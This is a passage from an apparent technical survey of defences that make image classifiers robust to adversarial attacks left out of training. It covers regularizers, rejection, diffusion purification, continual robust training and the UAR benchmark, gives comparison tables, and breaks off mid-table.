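Jin and Rinard (2020), in *Manifold Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, use no attacks in training at all. For each image x they draw a random vector r whose entries are all +ε or −ε, so that x + r and x − r are opposite corners of the L∞ cube. They then add two penalties to the loss:

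- The squared distance between the network's outputs at the two corners.
- A measure of how many ReLU units switch on or off between the corners. For a unit with inputs a and b at the two corners, it is |tanh(8a) − tanh(8b)|. Inputs of 0.1 and −0.1 give 1.33, while inputs of 1.1 and 0.9 give almost zero.

The first penalty resembles variation, but it uses a random pair of points instead of the worst pair, so it favours networks that are stable on average. Training took 3 hours on one GPU, compared with 80 hours for standard adversarial training.

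The first version of the paper reported 70.1% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 with 90.9% clean accuracy, well above any adversarially trained network in its comparison. The code page, *adversarial regularization*, lists similar figures for a released network, also under PGD. A revised version, with different training settings, reports 40.5% under PGD, 36.9% under an extended AutoAttack and 70.0% clean accuracy. Only the revised version includes results under an attack stronger than PGD. Because the two versions trained different networks, the difference between their results doesn't measure how much PGD overestimated the first network's robustness.

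The revised network scored 57.5% under the extended AutoAttack for L2 at a budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein's L∞-trained ResNet-18 scored 59.7% at the same budget, with 14 points more clean accuracy, so the regularizer's advantage is speed rather than better transfer. The transfer looks more impressive in Jin and Rinard's comparison because the L∞-trained network they compared it with scored under 5%.

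### Risk extrapolation across attacks

When a trainer already uses several attacks, a regularizer can act on the differences between them. Ibrahim, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Adversarial Robustness*, treat each attack as a separate data source and borrow risk extrapolation (REx), a method for generalizing to new data sources. It adds the variance of the losses to their average:

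$$\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}L_k+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(L_1,\dots,L_n)$$

If a network's losses on four known attacks are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, their mean is 1.0 and their variance is 0.2. With β = 1, the mean plus β times the variance is 1.2, so training would favor a network with a loss of 1.05 on all four attacks. The hope is that a network with equal losses on known attacks won't have a much higher loss on a new one. The variance penalty can also fall because losses on easy cases rise, and clean accuracy does drop.

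Ibrahim and colleagues added REx to avg training on clean images and three attacks: L∞ PGD, and DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner (CW), which both look for small changes that cause an error. They also added it to a network trained with MSD. Their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 were:

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack L∞ | AutoAttack L2 | StAdv | Recolouring | All Lp attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
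| L∞ | 80.8 | 44.8 | 57.7 | 12.1 | 50.5 | 16.9 |
| Avg | 80.0 | 33.5 | 59.2 | 4.0 | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Avg with REx | 76.8 | 43.1 | 58.4 | 31.8 | 63.5 | 23.5 |
| MSD | 78.6 | 42.8 | 61.1 | 17.6 | 56.0 | 16.5 |
| MSD with REx | 77.4 | 44.8 | 56.6 | 22.7 | 58.2 | 19.6 |

The last column leaves out a stronger CW attack on which no network exceeded 5.3%. The column's main gain, from 16.9% to 23.5%, is weak evidence of robustness to unseen attacks, because the L∞-trained network does worst on the ordinary CW attack, which avg training with REx included. On the Lp attacks that none of the networks had trained on, avg training with REx scored 27.9% and plain L∞ training scored 28.9%.

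Results on warps and recolouring are better evidence because no network trained on either. REx raised accuracy on both, whichever training method it was added to, though each result again depends on a single attack. On MNIST, REx also raised accuracy on Lp attacks left out of training. Avg training scored 34.6% on these attacks with REx and 3.4% without it, compared with 9.3% for L∞ training, while clean accuracy fell from 99.0% to 90.0%.

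## Rejecting or cleaning inputs instead of classifying them directly

Each defence described so far classifies every image as it receives it. A system can instead refuse to answer when the classifier is unsure, or use a generative model to clean the image before classifying it. Researchers have proposed both as ways to defend against attacks left out of training.

### Confidence-calibrated adversarial training

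Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to be confident in the right label everywhere inside the training ball. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, argue that low confidence can sensibly extend beyond the ball but high confidence can't, because a large enough change leads to images of other classes. Their method, CCAT, therefore trains the network to be less confident as the perturbation grows, in the hope that its confidence stays low outside the ball. At test time, the system rejects any image whose top label has a probability below a threshold.

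An attacker now needs the network to be confident in a wrong label, so the training attack maximizes the highest probability of any wrong class. If it finds a change δ to an image with true label y, the target probability for class k is

$$\tilde y_k=\lambda(\delta)\,\mathbb{1}[k=y]+\frac{1-\lambda(\delta)}{K},\qquad \lambda(\delta)=\Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty}{\varepsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

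where K is the number of classes and ρ is 10. The loss is the cross-entropy −Σ ỹₖ log fₖ(x + δ), where fₖ is the network's probability for class k. The other half of each batch consists of clean images with their ordinary labels. With ten classes and a budget of 0.03, the targets are:

| Size of change | λ | Target for the true class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
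| 0.003 | 0.349 | 41.4% | 6.5% |
| 0.015 | 0.001 | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 10% | 10% |

CCAT's fading targets also ease a conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. Suppose the data consist of two points with different labels, separated by exactly the attack budget. An attacker can move either point onto the other, so the network with the lowest adversarial training loss gives both the same label. If 30% of the data lie at one point, that network is wrong 30% of the time even without an attack. CCAT trains the network to be certain only at the points themselves, so it can label both correctly. On CIFAR-10, CCAT's clean error without rejection was 10.1%, compared with 19.4% for L∞ adversarial training and 8.3% for ordinary training.

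### Results with rejection

Stutz and colleagues set each network's threshold so that 99% of correctly classified clean images passed. The table gives CIFAR-10 error rates after rejection. CCAT, the first network and TRADES trained only on L∞ changes of up to 0.03, though TRADES used a larger network. MSD trained on L∞, L2 and L1, with smaller L2 and L1 budgets than those tested here.

| Training | L∞, 0.03 | L∞, 0.06 | L2, 2 | L1, 24 |
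|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 59.9 | 90.3 | 98.3 | 98.0 |
| TRADES | 43.5 | 81.0 | 70.9 | 96.9 |
| MSD | 53.2 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 68.6 |
| CCAT | 68.4 | 92.4 | 52.2 | 58.8 |

CCAT has the lowest error under L2 and L1 but the highest under both L∞ budgets. On other datasets, it generalized better to larger L∞ changes than L∞ training did. Its error on SVHN at 0.06 was 53.1%, compared with 87.1%, and its error on MNIST at 0.4 was 11.9%, compared with 100%.

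The L2 figure for CCAT must be too low. An L∞ change of 0.03 has an L2 length of at most 1.66, so an L2 attacker with a budget of 2 can make every change the L∞ attacker can. The L2 error should therefore be at least as high as the L∞ error of about 68%, but the L2 attacks found only 52.2%. The same thing happened on SVHN, where the L2 error was 29.0% and the L∞ error was 39.1%.

The L2 attacks missed these images even though Stutz and colleagues searched unusually hard, with seven kinds of attack and many restarts. On SVHN, their main L∞ attack found an error of 5.0% with 200 steps and 22.8% with 1,000, while all the L∞ attacks together reached 39.1%. For an adversarially trained network, the corresponding errors were 46.2%, 49.9% and 56.0%. Gradient masking is a likely reason, since CCAT's output is nearly flat where the network is unsure. The L1 error may also be too low.

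Error rates with rejection also can't be compared with ordinary robust error. Suppose a network accepts 100 clean images and labels them all correctly. An attacker can make it confidently wrong on 30 and wrong with low confidence on another 50, so it rejects those 50. The ordinary robust error is 80%, but the error with rejection is 30%. In one CIFAR-10 test, CCAT's L∞ error was 63.0% with rejection and 95.0% without it. For an adversarially trained network, rejection made almost no difference (60.9% with it and 61.3% without).

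The lower figure is relevant only if rejecting an image does no harm. An attacker who just wants to stop the system from answering can do so by making the network unsure, which CCAT's training makes easy. A person can check a rejected medical scan, but a self-driving car has to act even when it rejects an image.

### Diffusion purification

Purification aims to label every image by removing the perturbation first. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, do this with a diffusion model trained only on clean images. Their method, DiffPure, has three steps:

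1. Add random noise to the received image x, giving √α x + √(1 − α) n, where n is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Run the diffusion model's denoising process from that noise level back to zero.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The noise level t* ranges from 0 (no noise) to 1 (almost pure noise). At t* = 0.1, α is about 0.90 with the usual settings, so the process multiplies pixel values by about 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.32. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, where an L∞ perturbation of 8/255 becomes about 0.06. The noise's standard deviation is therefore about five times the size of the perturbation.

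Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distributions of clean and attacked images closer together. But too much noise also removes what distinguishes the classes. The best noise level depended on the attack: 0.075 for L∞, 0.1 for L2 and 0.15 for StAdv warps. A defender who doesn't know the attack has to compromise, and Nie and colleagues used 0.125 for their main test of unseen attacks on CIFAR-10:

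| Defence | Clean | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 1 | StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ training | 86.8 | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 |
| L2 training | 85.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 |
| StAdv training | 86.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 |
| PAT, self-bounded | 82.4 | 30.2 | 34.9 | 46.4 |
| DiffPure | 88.2 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 55.0 |

DiffPure outperformed each specialist model on the attack that model was trained against, without training on any of those attacks itself. The comparison omits AlexNet-bounded PAT, which had scored 64.5% on StAdv, though with much lower clean accuracy.

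*Threat Model-Agnostic Adversarial Defense using Diffusion Models* (Blau, Ganz et al., 2022) tested a similar purifier on two L∞ and two L2 budgets. It averaged 39.7% accuracy, compared with about 34% for PAT. At L∞ 8/255 it scored 51.1%, while the best L∞-trained network in the comparison scored 66.4%. The paper's supplement reports a 53.1% average for the same purifier on 1,000 test images. The gap between 39.7% and 53.1% is too large to come from the choice of images, so the attacks probably differed in strength.

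### Later evaluations of purification

Purifiers are hard to evaluate because an attacker needs gradients through a long, random process. Successive evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10, all with an L∞ budget of 8/255, gave much lower accuracies. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, list them alongside their own:

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| An older test designed for purifiers | 81.4 |
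| Nie and colleagues | 71.3 |
| Lee and Kim | 51.1 |
| Li and colleagues | 45.8 |

Doubling the last attack's effort in either of two ways left accuracy at about 46%, so that figure may be close to the true accuracy. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* also treats the original result as an overestimate, and *NADD* (2026) uses the third evaluation in the table as its standard.

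That evaluation comes from *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023), which also compares purifiers with adversarially trained networks. Lee and Kim ran two attacks on each defence, and the table gives the lower of the two accuracies. All the classifiers are WideResNet-28-10 networks, and the first row uses the best adversarially trained one for each norm.

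| Defence | L∞, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on the same norm | 63.4 | 78.8 |
| DiffPure | 46.8 | 79.5 |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 55.8 | 83.6 |

Lee and Kim's purifier repeats the cleaning eight times, starting with little noise and adding more in later rounds. DiffPure no longer beats adversarial training on L∞, but both purifiers still do at least as well as adversarial training on L2. They also use the same classifier and diffusion model for both norms, while the results in the first row come from two separately trained networks. The evidence therefore still supports purification across Lp norms, though it works less well than first reported.

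The gap also varies by dataset. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget of 4/255, DiffPure had 38.7% robust accuracy and 71.5% clean accuracy, while the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 had 39.1% and 63.9%. On SVHN, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 34.3%, compared with 60.9% for the best adversarially trained network.

In early work, Nie and colleagues found that purifying images before passing them to an adversarially trained classifier improved robustness. When Lee and Kim tested this, purification instead lowered one such classifier's accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%.

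Lee and Kim didn't retest StAdv, so DiffPure's 55.0% accuracy against its warps may also be too high. Purifiers do badly against AdvDiff, an attack that creates adversarial images with a diffusion model. In *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure had 21.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack, and the best of five purifiers had 34.0%.

Li and colleagues improved DiffPure by fine-tuning the diffusion model to turn noisy attacked images back into clean ones. This raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.4 points on average, but it requires training on adversarial examples, which the original DiffPure did not. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that purifiers mostly smooth perturbations and rarely restore the clean image.

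### Purifying blur, occlusion and warps

Smoothing works poorly against blur. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours turns a sharp edge in a row of four pixels (0, 0, 1, 1) into a gradual ramp (0, 0.33, 0.67, 1). A clean photograph could easily contain this ramp, so a model that moves images towards more likely ones would probably change it little. Undoing the blur requires changing pixels by 0.33, and changes that large could also turn some images into another class.

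Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, estimate the clean image and the perturbation together. Let f(x, v) be the result of applying a perturbation with parameters v, such as a blur pattern or a flow field, to an image x. Given a received image x_adv, NAPPure looks for

$$\min_{x,v}\ \mathbb{E}\lVert D(x+\sigma n)-x\rVert_2^2+\lambda_1\phi(v)+\lambda_2\lVert x_{\text{adv}}-f(x,v)\rVert_2^2$$

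The first term adds noise to x and measures how well the denoiser D restores it, which is a rough test of whether x looks like an ordinary image. The second penalizes large perturbations. The third is small when applying the perturbation to x reproduces the received image. NAPPure starts with the received image as x and no perturbation, then adjusts x and v in turn, usually for 500 rounds.

Standard purification is the special case where f adds v to x and the objective does not penalize large perturbations. For any x, some v then equals the difference between x and the received image, so the second and third terms no longer affect the choice of x. Only the search for a likely image remains, and nothing in the objective keeps that image close to the one received.

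The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 and average accuracy over blur, patches and warps on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 types of traffic sign. The adversarially trained networks were trained on the same type of perturbation they were tested on.

| Defence | Blur | Patch | Warp | L∞, 8/255 | GTSRB average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 20.1 | 76.4 | 14.3 | 35.4 | 33.8 |
| DiffPure | 59.4 | 69.7 | 23.1 | 79.1 | 43.2 |
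| NAPPure, type known | 66.4 | 76.8 | 48.2 | 82.8 | 70.8 |
| NAPPure, type unknown | 60.5 | 76.4 | 25.4 | 76.6 | 56.9 |

These accuracies are probably too high. DiffPure scores 79.1% under L∞ noise here, but about 46% in the strongest evaluation at the same budget. The two evaluations used different diffusion models, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points. NAPPure's long search may be even harder to attack than DiffPure, so its lead over DiffPure is uncertain too. The patch test also favours NAPPure, because the patch always covered the centre of the image, close to where NAPPure's search for a patch starts.

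NAPPure's larger gains depend on knowing the perturbation type in advance. When the type is unknown, a joint version applies all four types in sequence and learns a weight for each. On CIFAR-10, averaged over blur, patches and warps, NAPPure leads DiffPure by 13 points when the type is known, but the joint version leads by only three.

The joint version did better than DiffPure, 54.5% to 30.0%, when an attacker combined weaker forms of all four perturbations on GTSRB. But it had a model of all four, and Nan and colleagues didn't test it on a type it had no model of.

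## Updating a trained model when a new attack appears

None of the defences so far resists every attack researchers have tried on it. A defender can also plan to update the model each time a new attack appears. The update has to be quick and keep the model robust to the attacks it could already handle.

### Continual adaptive robustness

Dai and colleagues named this goal continual adaptive robustness in their 2024 position paper. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, define it with two limits on the loss and a grace period Δt. At any time, the defender knows some set of attacks, and the union loss is the average loss when the worst known attack hits each image. A defence meets the goal if the union loss always stays within these limits:

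- δ_unknown, while the defender has known any of the attacks for less than Δt.
- δ_known, which is lower, at all other times.

Suppose the loss is the error rate, the limits are 80% and 50%, and the grace period is one day. If someone publishes a warping attack at noon on Monday, the union error with warps included may be as high as 80% until noon on Tuesday, and must be 50% or less after that.

Retraining from scratch on every known attack can give a low union loss, but it takes a long time. Training once for robustness to unseen attacks avoids that extra time but leaves the loss high. Continual robust training is a compromise in which the defender trains on the attacks known at the start, then fine-tunes briefly whenever a new one appears.

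### Why plain fine-tuning forgets

If the defender fine-tunes on the new attack alone, nothing in the training loss keeps the network robust to the old ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, analyse what happens when a network trained on attack p moves a distance d in weight space while learning attack q. For small moves, the average loss over both attacks changes by at most about

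$$-\lVert\nabla R_{\text{avg}}\rVert\, d\cos\psi+\tfrac12\lambda_{\max}d^2$$

Here ∇R_avg is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is the angle between ∇R_avg and the gradient for q, and λ_max is the largest curvature of the average loss. The first term is the benefit of learning q and grows in proportion to d. The second term can cancel that benefit and grows with the square of d.

Suppose a model has been trained on attack p until its loss on p is at a minimum, and is then updated on a new attack q. An update of size d lowers the loss on q by d and raises the loss on p by 5d². At d = 0.1, the loss on q falls by 0.1 and the loss on p rises by 0.05. At d = 0.3, the loss on q falls by 0.3, but the loss on p rises by 0.45. The average of the two losses is lower than before the update only if d is below 0.2.

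Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network on eleven attacks in turn, for three epochs each. They measured accuracy under all eleven before and after each stage. Training on wood-grain patterns lowered the eleven accuracies by a total of 119 points, while training on Gabor noise raised them by 71. Added up over all the stages, average accuracy fell by 14 points. (The paper's text gives a total loss of 36 points, but the changes in its full table add up to 158.)

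*Defense without Forgetting* (2024) found substantial forgetting in every attack sequence it tested, and more when the sequence went from difficult attacks to easy ones. It proposes a form of self-distillation for defenders who no longer have the data from earlier attacks. Dai and colleagues assume an easier case, where the defender still has the training images and the code for every old attack. The defender can then mix old attacks into the fine-tuning, which is known as replay.

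### A bound on the loss gap between attacks

Regularized continual robust training, Dai and colleagues' method, combines replay with a penalty based on a theorem about two attacks on the same network. Let h(x) be the network's logits for an image x, and let C_k(x) be the perturbation set for attack k. If L₁ is the larger of the two expected worst-case losses, then with high probability

$$L_1-L_2\le M(r_1+r_2)+D,\qquad r_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x'\in C_k(x_i)}\lVert h(x')-h(x_i)\rVert_2$$

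M is the most the loss can change per unit of distance between logits. D allows for sampling error and shrinks as the number of images n grows. In their conference slides, Dai and colleagues call r_k the radius of attack k because it measures how far the attack can push the logits from their values on the clean image.

Like the proof of the variation bound, this proof starts by comparing the logits of the worst point under each attack. The distance between them is at most the sum of their distances from the clean image's logits, by the triangle inequality. Each of those distances is at most the largest in its perturbation set, so the average distance over images between the two worst points' logits is at most r₁ + r₂.

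In the earlier example with a circle inside a square, the radii are 1 and 1.12. With M = √2, the gap is therefore at most 3.0, slightly below the variation bound of 3.16. The new bound also applies when neither perturbation set contains the other, as with noise and warps. A similar bound holds for the distances between features in the layer before the logits.

The theorem requires a loss that has an upper limit and changes gradually with the logits. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, and the error rate jumps at the decision boundary, so neither meets the requirements exactly. A capped cross-entropy would.

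A larger gap in the argument is that the defender can reduce the radius only for known attacks, and the theorem doesn't imply that doing so will shrink the radius for an unknown attack. The theorem also compares two attacks on one network, so it can't show how much robustness a network will lose from one update to the next. Dai and colleagues list this second point as future work.

### The penalty and the replay rule

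The penalty, adversarial ℓ2 regularization (ALR), adds the radius of the attack in use, multiplied by a weight λ, to the training loss. It resembles variation regularization, but measures distances from the clean image instead of between two altered versions of it. The variation penalty is always one to two times as large as ALR. To save time, Dai and colleagues estimate the radius with a single gradient step.

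The full method works as follows:

1. Train for 100 epochs on the first attack, with the penalty.
2. When a new attack appears, add it to the list of known attacks and fine-tune for 10 epochs.
3. For each batch during fine-tuning, draw one attack from the list, with a probability proportional to its running error. Use that attack for both the training loss and the penalty.

The sampling rule comes from E-AT, which used it for L1 and L∞. For example, the list might now have three attacks, with running errors of 30% for L2, 35% for StAdv and 60% for L∞. Dividing each error by their sum, 125%, gives sampling probabilities of 24%, 28% and 48%.

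If the number is 0.40, the network trains on StAdv for the whole batch. Suppose it gets 45% of that batch wrong, and the running average gives each new batch a weight of one-tenth. StAdv's running error then rises to 36%, and its probability of being chosen for the next batch rises to 28.6%. The other two running errors stay the same until their attacks are chosen again, so the defender may notice a little late if the network is forgetting how to resist those attacks.

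### Accuracy before and after each update

The main test used a WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, with attacks arriving in the order L2, StAdv, L∞, recolouring. The table compares four ways to fine-tune: on the newest attack only, with replay, with replay and ALR, and with max training on all known attacks. The first, second and fourth methods start from the plain L2-trained network. "Union" covers the attacks known at each stage, and "Hours" is the time for that stage alone.

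| Stage | Method | Clean | L2 | StAdv | L∞ | Recolouring | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Plain | 91.2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 28.4 | 44.9 | 69.7 | 8.7 |
| L2 | ALR | 89.4 | 69.8 | 48.2 | 34.0 | 65.5 | 69.8 | 17.2 |
| Add StAdv | Newest only | 80.9 | 45.5 | 54.5 | 6.1 | 42.0 | 41.1 | 2.8 |
| | Replay | 84.7 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 14.4 | 51.1 | 48.1 | 2.4 |
| | Replay and ALR | 86.0 | 59.2 | 65.1 | 15.4 | 63.3 | 55.8 | 3.5 |
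| | Max | 83.7 | 57.1 | 58.7 | 12.5 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 4.0 |
| Add L∞ | Newest only | 88.0 | 70.5 | 11.2 | 41.6 | 63.5 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| | Replay | 85.1 | 67.3 | 48.1 | 33.4 | 62.5 | 29.0 | 2.3 |
| | Replay and ALR | 86.6 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 36.6 | 72.2 | 35.7 | 2.9 |
| | Max | 83.2 | 65.6 | 56.7 | 36.9 | 65.7 | 35.2 | 5.6 |
| Add recolouring | Newest only | 90.4 | 66.5 | 3.9 | 29.6 | 69.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| | Replay | 86.6 | 68.8 | 44.8 | 36.0 | 68.1 | 29.4 | 2.3 |
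| | Replay and ALR | 87.6 | 68.1 | 58.5 | 36.4 | 72.4 | 34.9 | 3.4 |
| | Max | 83.6 | 66.2 | 57.5 | 37.8 | 69.3 | 36.0 | 8.5 |

Without replay, the network loses most of its robustness to StAdv as soon as it trains on L∞ attacks. The ALR penalty reduces this drop but doesn't replace replay. With ALR and no replay, StAdv accuracy fell from 61.5% to 47.3% after training on L∞ attacks, and to 25.8% after training on recolouring attacks.

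Much of the final robustness was there before any update. The L2-trained network with ALR started with a union accuracy of 31.3% over all four attacks and ended with 34.9% after three updates. The first update, on StAdv, cut union accuracy to 15.3%, mainly by halving L∞ accuracy, so adapting to one attack can leave a network more vulnerable to the next.

The starting network's high StAdv accuracy also depends on the penalty's weight. That network reached 48.2% with λ = 1, but a similar one with λ = 0.5 reached only 17.4%. The second network was more accurate under elastic warps than one trained without the penalty (48.8% versus 45.1%), and its union accuracy over twelve attacks was also higher (5.9% versus 0.1%).

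Dai and colleagues repeated the experiment on ImageNette and CIFAR-100, and with a second sequence: L∞, StAdv, recolouring, L2. These are the union accuracies over all four attacks at the end:

| Dataset and first attack | Replay | Replay and ALR | Max fine-tuning | Max from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 29.4 | 34.9 | 36.0 | 37.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 37.2 | 38.2 | 41.5 | 37.4 |
| ImageNette, L2 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 41.4 | 55.3 |
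| ImageNette, L∞ | 50.6 | 52.0 | 54.2 | 55.3 |
| CIFAR-100, L2 | 10.6 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 18.7 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ | 15.8 | 16.0 | 18.6 | 19.2 |

Max fine-tuning, which uses no penalty, is more accurate than the regularized method in five of the six cases. The regularized method's main advantage is speed. On CIFAR-10, its last update took about 3.4 hours, compared with about 8 for max fine-tuning and more than 50 for max training from scratch. The tests did not combine max fine-tuning with the ALR penalty, so it is unclear whether the penalty would improve it.

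In a separate test of 144 pairs of first and second attacks on ImageNette, adding ALR only during fine-tuning usually raised union accuracy, by up to 8.7 points, but lowered clean accuracy. Replacing ALR's search with random noise helped in initial training but usually hurt in fine-tuning.

### Choosing the next attack as a bandit problem

Sampling by running error favours attacks that the network handles badly, even if more training on them no longer helps. In *Generalizing Robustness from ℓp to Unforeseen Attack via Calibrated Adversarial Sampling*, a 2025 workshop paper, Wang and colleagues instead adjust the sampling probabilities during fine-tuning to balance robustness across attacks. Their method, calibrated adversarial sampling (CAS), begins with a robustness test and a warm-up phase. It frames sampling as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces slot machines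 with unknown payouts and must divide plays between those that have paid well and those tried less often.

CAS treats each attack as a machine whose reward R combines how fast the loss on that attack has fallen in recent batches with how training on it appears to affect the loss on other attacks. Suppose the loss on blur falls from 1.2 to 1.0 between two blur batches, and three of the four batches in between used L∞ noise. L∞ then gets three-quarters of the credit, 0.75 × log(1.2/1.0) ≈ 0.14. This division is crude because an attack that made blur robustness worse would still share the credit if the loss fell overall.

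An attack's probability is proportional to its score, multiplied by any importance weight the defender has set:

$$\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

N_v is the number of times CAS has chosen attack v, and N is the total for all attacks. With α = 10, the value Wang and colleagues used, and equal weights, three attacks might have these scores:

| Attack | Reward | Times chosen | First term | Second term | Probability |
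|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 0.02 | 50 | 1.22 | 0.43 | 30% |
| StAdv | −0.01 | 30 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 27% |
| L∞ | 0.05 | 20 | 1.65 | 0.68 | 43% |

If a fourth attack joined the list now, with a count of one and no reward yet, its second term would be about 3, giving it a probability of 43%. The rule therefore suits a sequence of new attacks. However, the main experiments trained the network on all 21 attacks from the start and tested it on the same 21, so they show how well CAS balances known attacks rather than how well it handles unforeseen ones.

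The weighted average robust accuracies after ten epochs of fine-tuning were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 33.5 | 16.6 | 40.2 | 0 |
| Fixed order | 51.2 | 27.1 | 53.0 | 2,375 |
| Random (SAT) | 51.4 | 27.5 | 55.9 | 2,387 |
| Running error (E-AT) | 51.5 | 27.6 | 56.3 | 2,391 |
| CAS | 51.8 | 28.0 | 57.8 | 2,408 |
| Gradient projection (PCGrad) | 52.1 | 28.1 | 57.6 | 47,824 |

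CAS scores 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than sampling attacks by running error, and results vary by 0.3 to 0.7 points between runs. It also has one to two points more clean accuracy and takes a twentieth of the time of PCGrad, which runs every attack on every batch. But even a fixed cycle through the attacks gets most of the gain, whereas three-epoch blocks lose 14 points. This suggests that frequent switching matters more than how the defender chooses the next attack.

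### Recovery as a goal alongside prevention

In a position paper, Dai and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a defence partly by how quickly it recovers from a new attack, because a single model is unlikely to resist every future attack. The usual definition of robustness does not consider what happens after a new attack succeeds. They call their broader goal adversarial resilience, which requires high clean accuracy, robustness to earlier attacks, some robustness to new ones, and a quick return to the normal error limit after each new attack.

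Resilience is harder to achieve than continual adaptive robustness, because the defender sees only the altered inputs that arrive after deployment. These inputs lack correct labels and clean originals, and there may be too few of them to learn from. An attacker who knows the model trains on incoming data can also send inputs designed to damage it. Continual adaptive robustness avoids these problems by assuming that the defender learns the definition of each new attack and can run it on clean, labelled training images.

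That assumption also leaves part of the exposure uncounted. In the 2025 definition, the grace period starts when the defender learns of an attack, and the union loss leaves out attacks the defender doesn't know about. If an attacker uses a new warp for 30 days before anyone notices and the update then takes four hours, the model is exposed for just over 30 days, but only the four hours count. The position paper's version is stricter because it also limits the loss under attacks that only the attacker knows. Dai and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper that real deployments would need a monitoring system to detect and reconstruct new attacks.

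Even with immediate notice, the first CIFAR-10 sequence would need high error limits. When L∞ attacks are introduced, the network updated on L2 and StAdv has a union error of about 85%, so δ_unknown must be at least that high. The error is still 65% after the final update, so δ_known must be at least 65%.

Quick recovery is less useful when a single successful attack can do serious harm. The position paper's examples include social media filters and face authentication. For filters, the aim is to stop the same trick from working for long, and a few missed posts may be tolerable. In face authentication, one successful impersonation may do its damage before any update can help.

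## Benchmarks that hold attacks out of training

The scores in earlier sections are hard to compare because each research team chose its own attacks and budgets. Several benchmarks fix both and reserve some attacks for testing. They differ in how they combine accuracies into one score, and that choice can change which defence looks best.

### UAR

The same accuracy can be good under one attack and poor under another. If networks trained on a certain warp reach only 45% accuracy against it, then 40% is impressive for a network that never trained on it. Kang and colleagues therefore divide a network's accuracy by what adversarial training on that very attack achieves:

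$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

UAR stands for Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness. Acc is the network's accuracy under attack A at budget εₖ. ATA, the adversarial training accuracy, is the best accuracy that any reference network trained on A reaches at that budget. On ImageNet-100, the reference networks are all ResNet-50s.

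This is how the score works for elastic warps, using the real reference accuracies and a made-up network:

| Budget | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (ATA) | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
| Example network | 80 | 70 | 40 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 215 |

The example network's UAR is 100 × 215/402.3, or 53.4. It would be 88.7 with only the two smallest budgets and 6.3 with only the two largest.

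To limit the effect of this choice, Kang and colleagues first found the smallest and largest useful budgets, much as they had for their first transfer grid. They then picked the six budgets in that range whose reference accuracies were closest to those for L∞ noise. For Gabor noise, they chose 6.25, 12.5, 25, 400, 800 and 1,600 from ten candidates that doubled from 6.25 to 3,200.

The match is sometimes poor. At the largest fog budget, the reference accuracy is still 64.7%, compared with 12.9% for L∞ noise. The procedure also stops raising a budget once the images confuse people, which may explain the high accuracy on fog.

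A score of 100 is hard to reach even for a network trained against the attack it is tested on, because the six reference accuracies can come from six different networks. For example, the best L∞-trained network scored 89.1 on L∞ noise.

### Mean UAR on ImageNet-100

Mean UAR is the average of a model's UAR scores over six attacks: L1 noise, elastic warps, JPEG-space changes, fog, snow and Gabor noise. Kang and colleagues ask designers not to train on these six. The fog and snow attacks search for the most damaging weather pattern instead of drawing one at random. In Kang and colleagues' examples, faint snowflakes placed by the attack caused more errors than heavy random snow.

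They trained 48 networks, each against one attack at one budget, and also trained some on two attacks at once. The budgets below are on a scale from 0 to 255, and the L∞ and L2 columns give UAR on those attacks.

| Training | Clean | L∞ | L2 | Mean UAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
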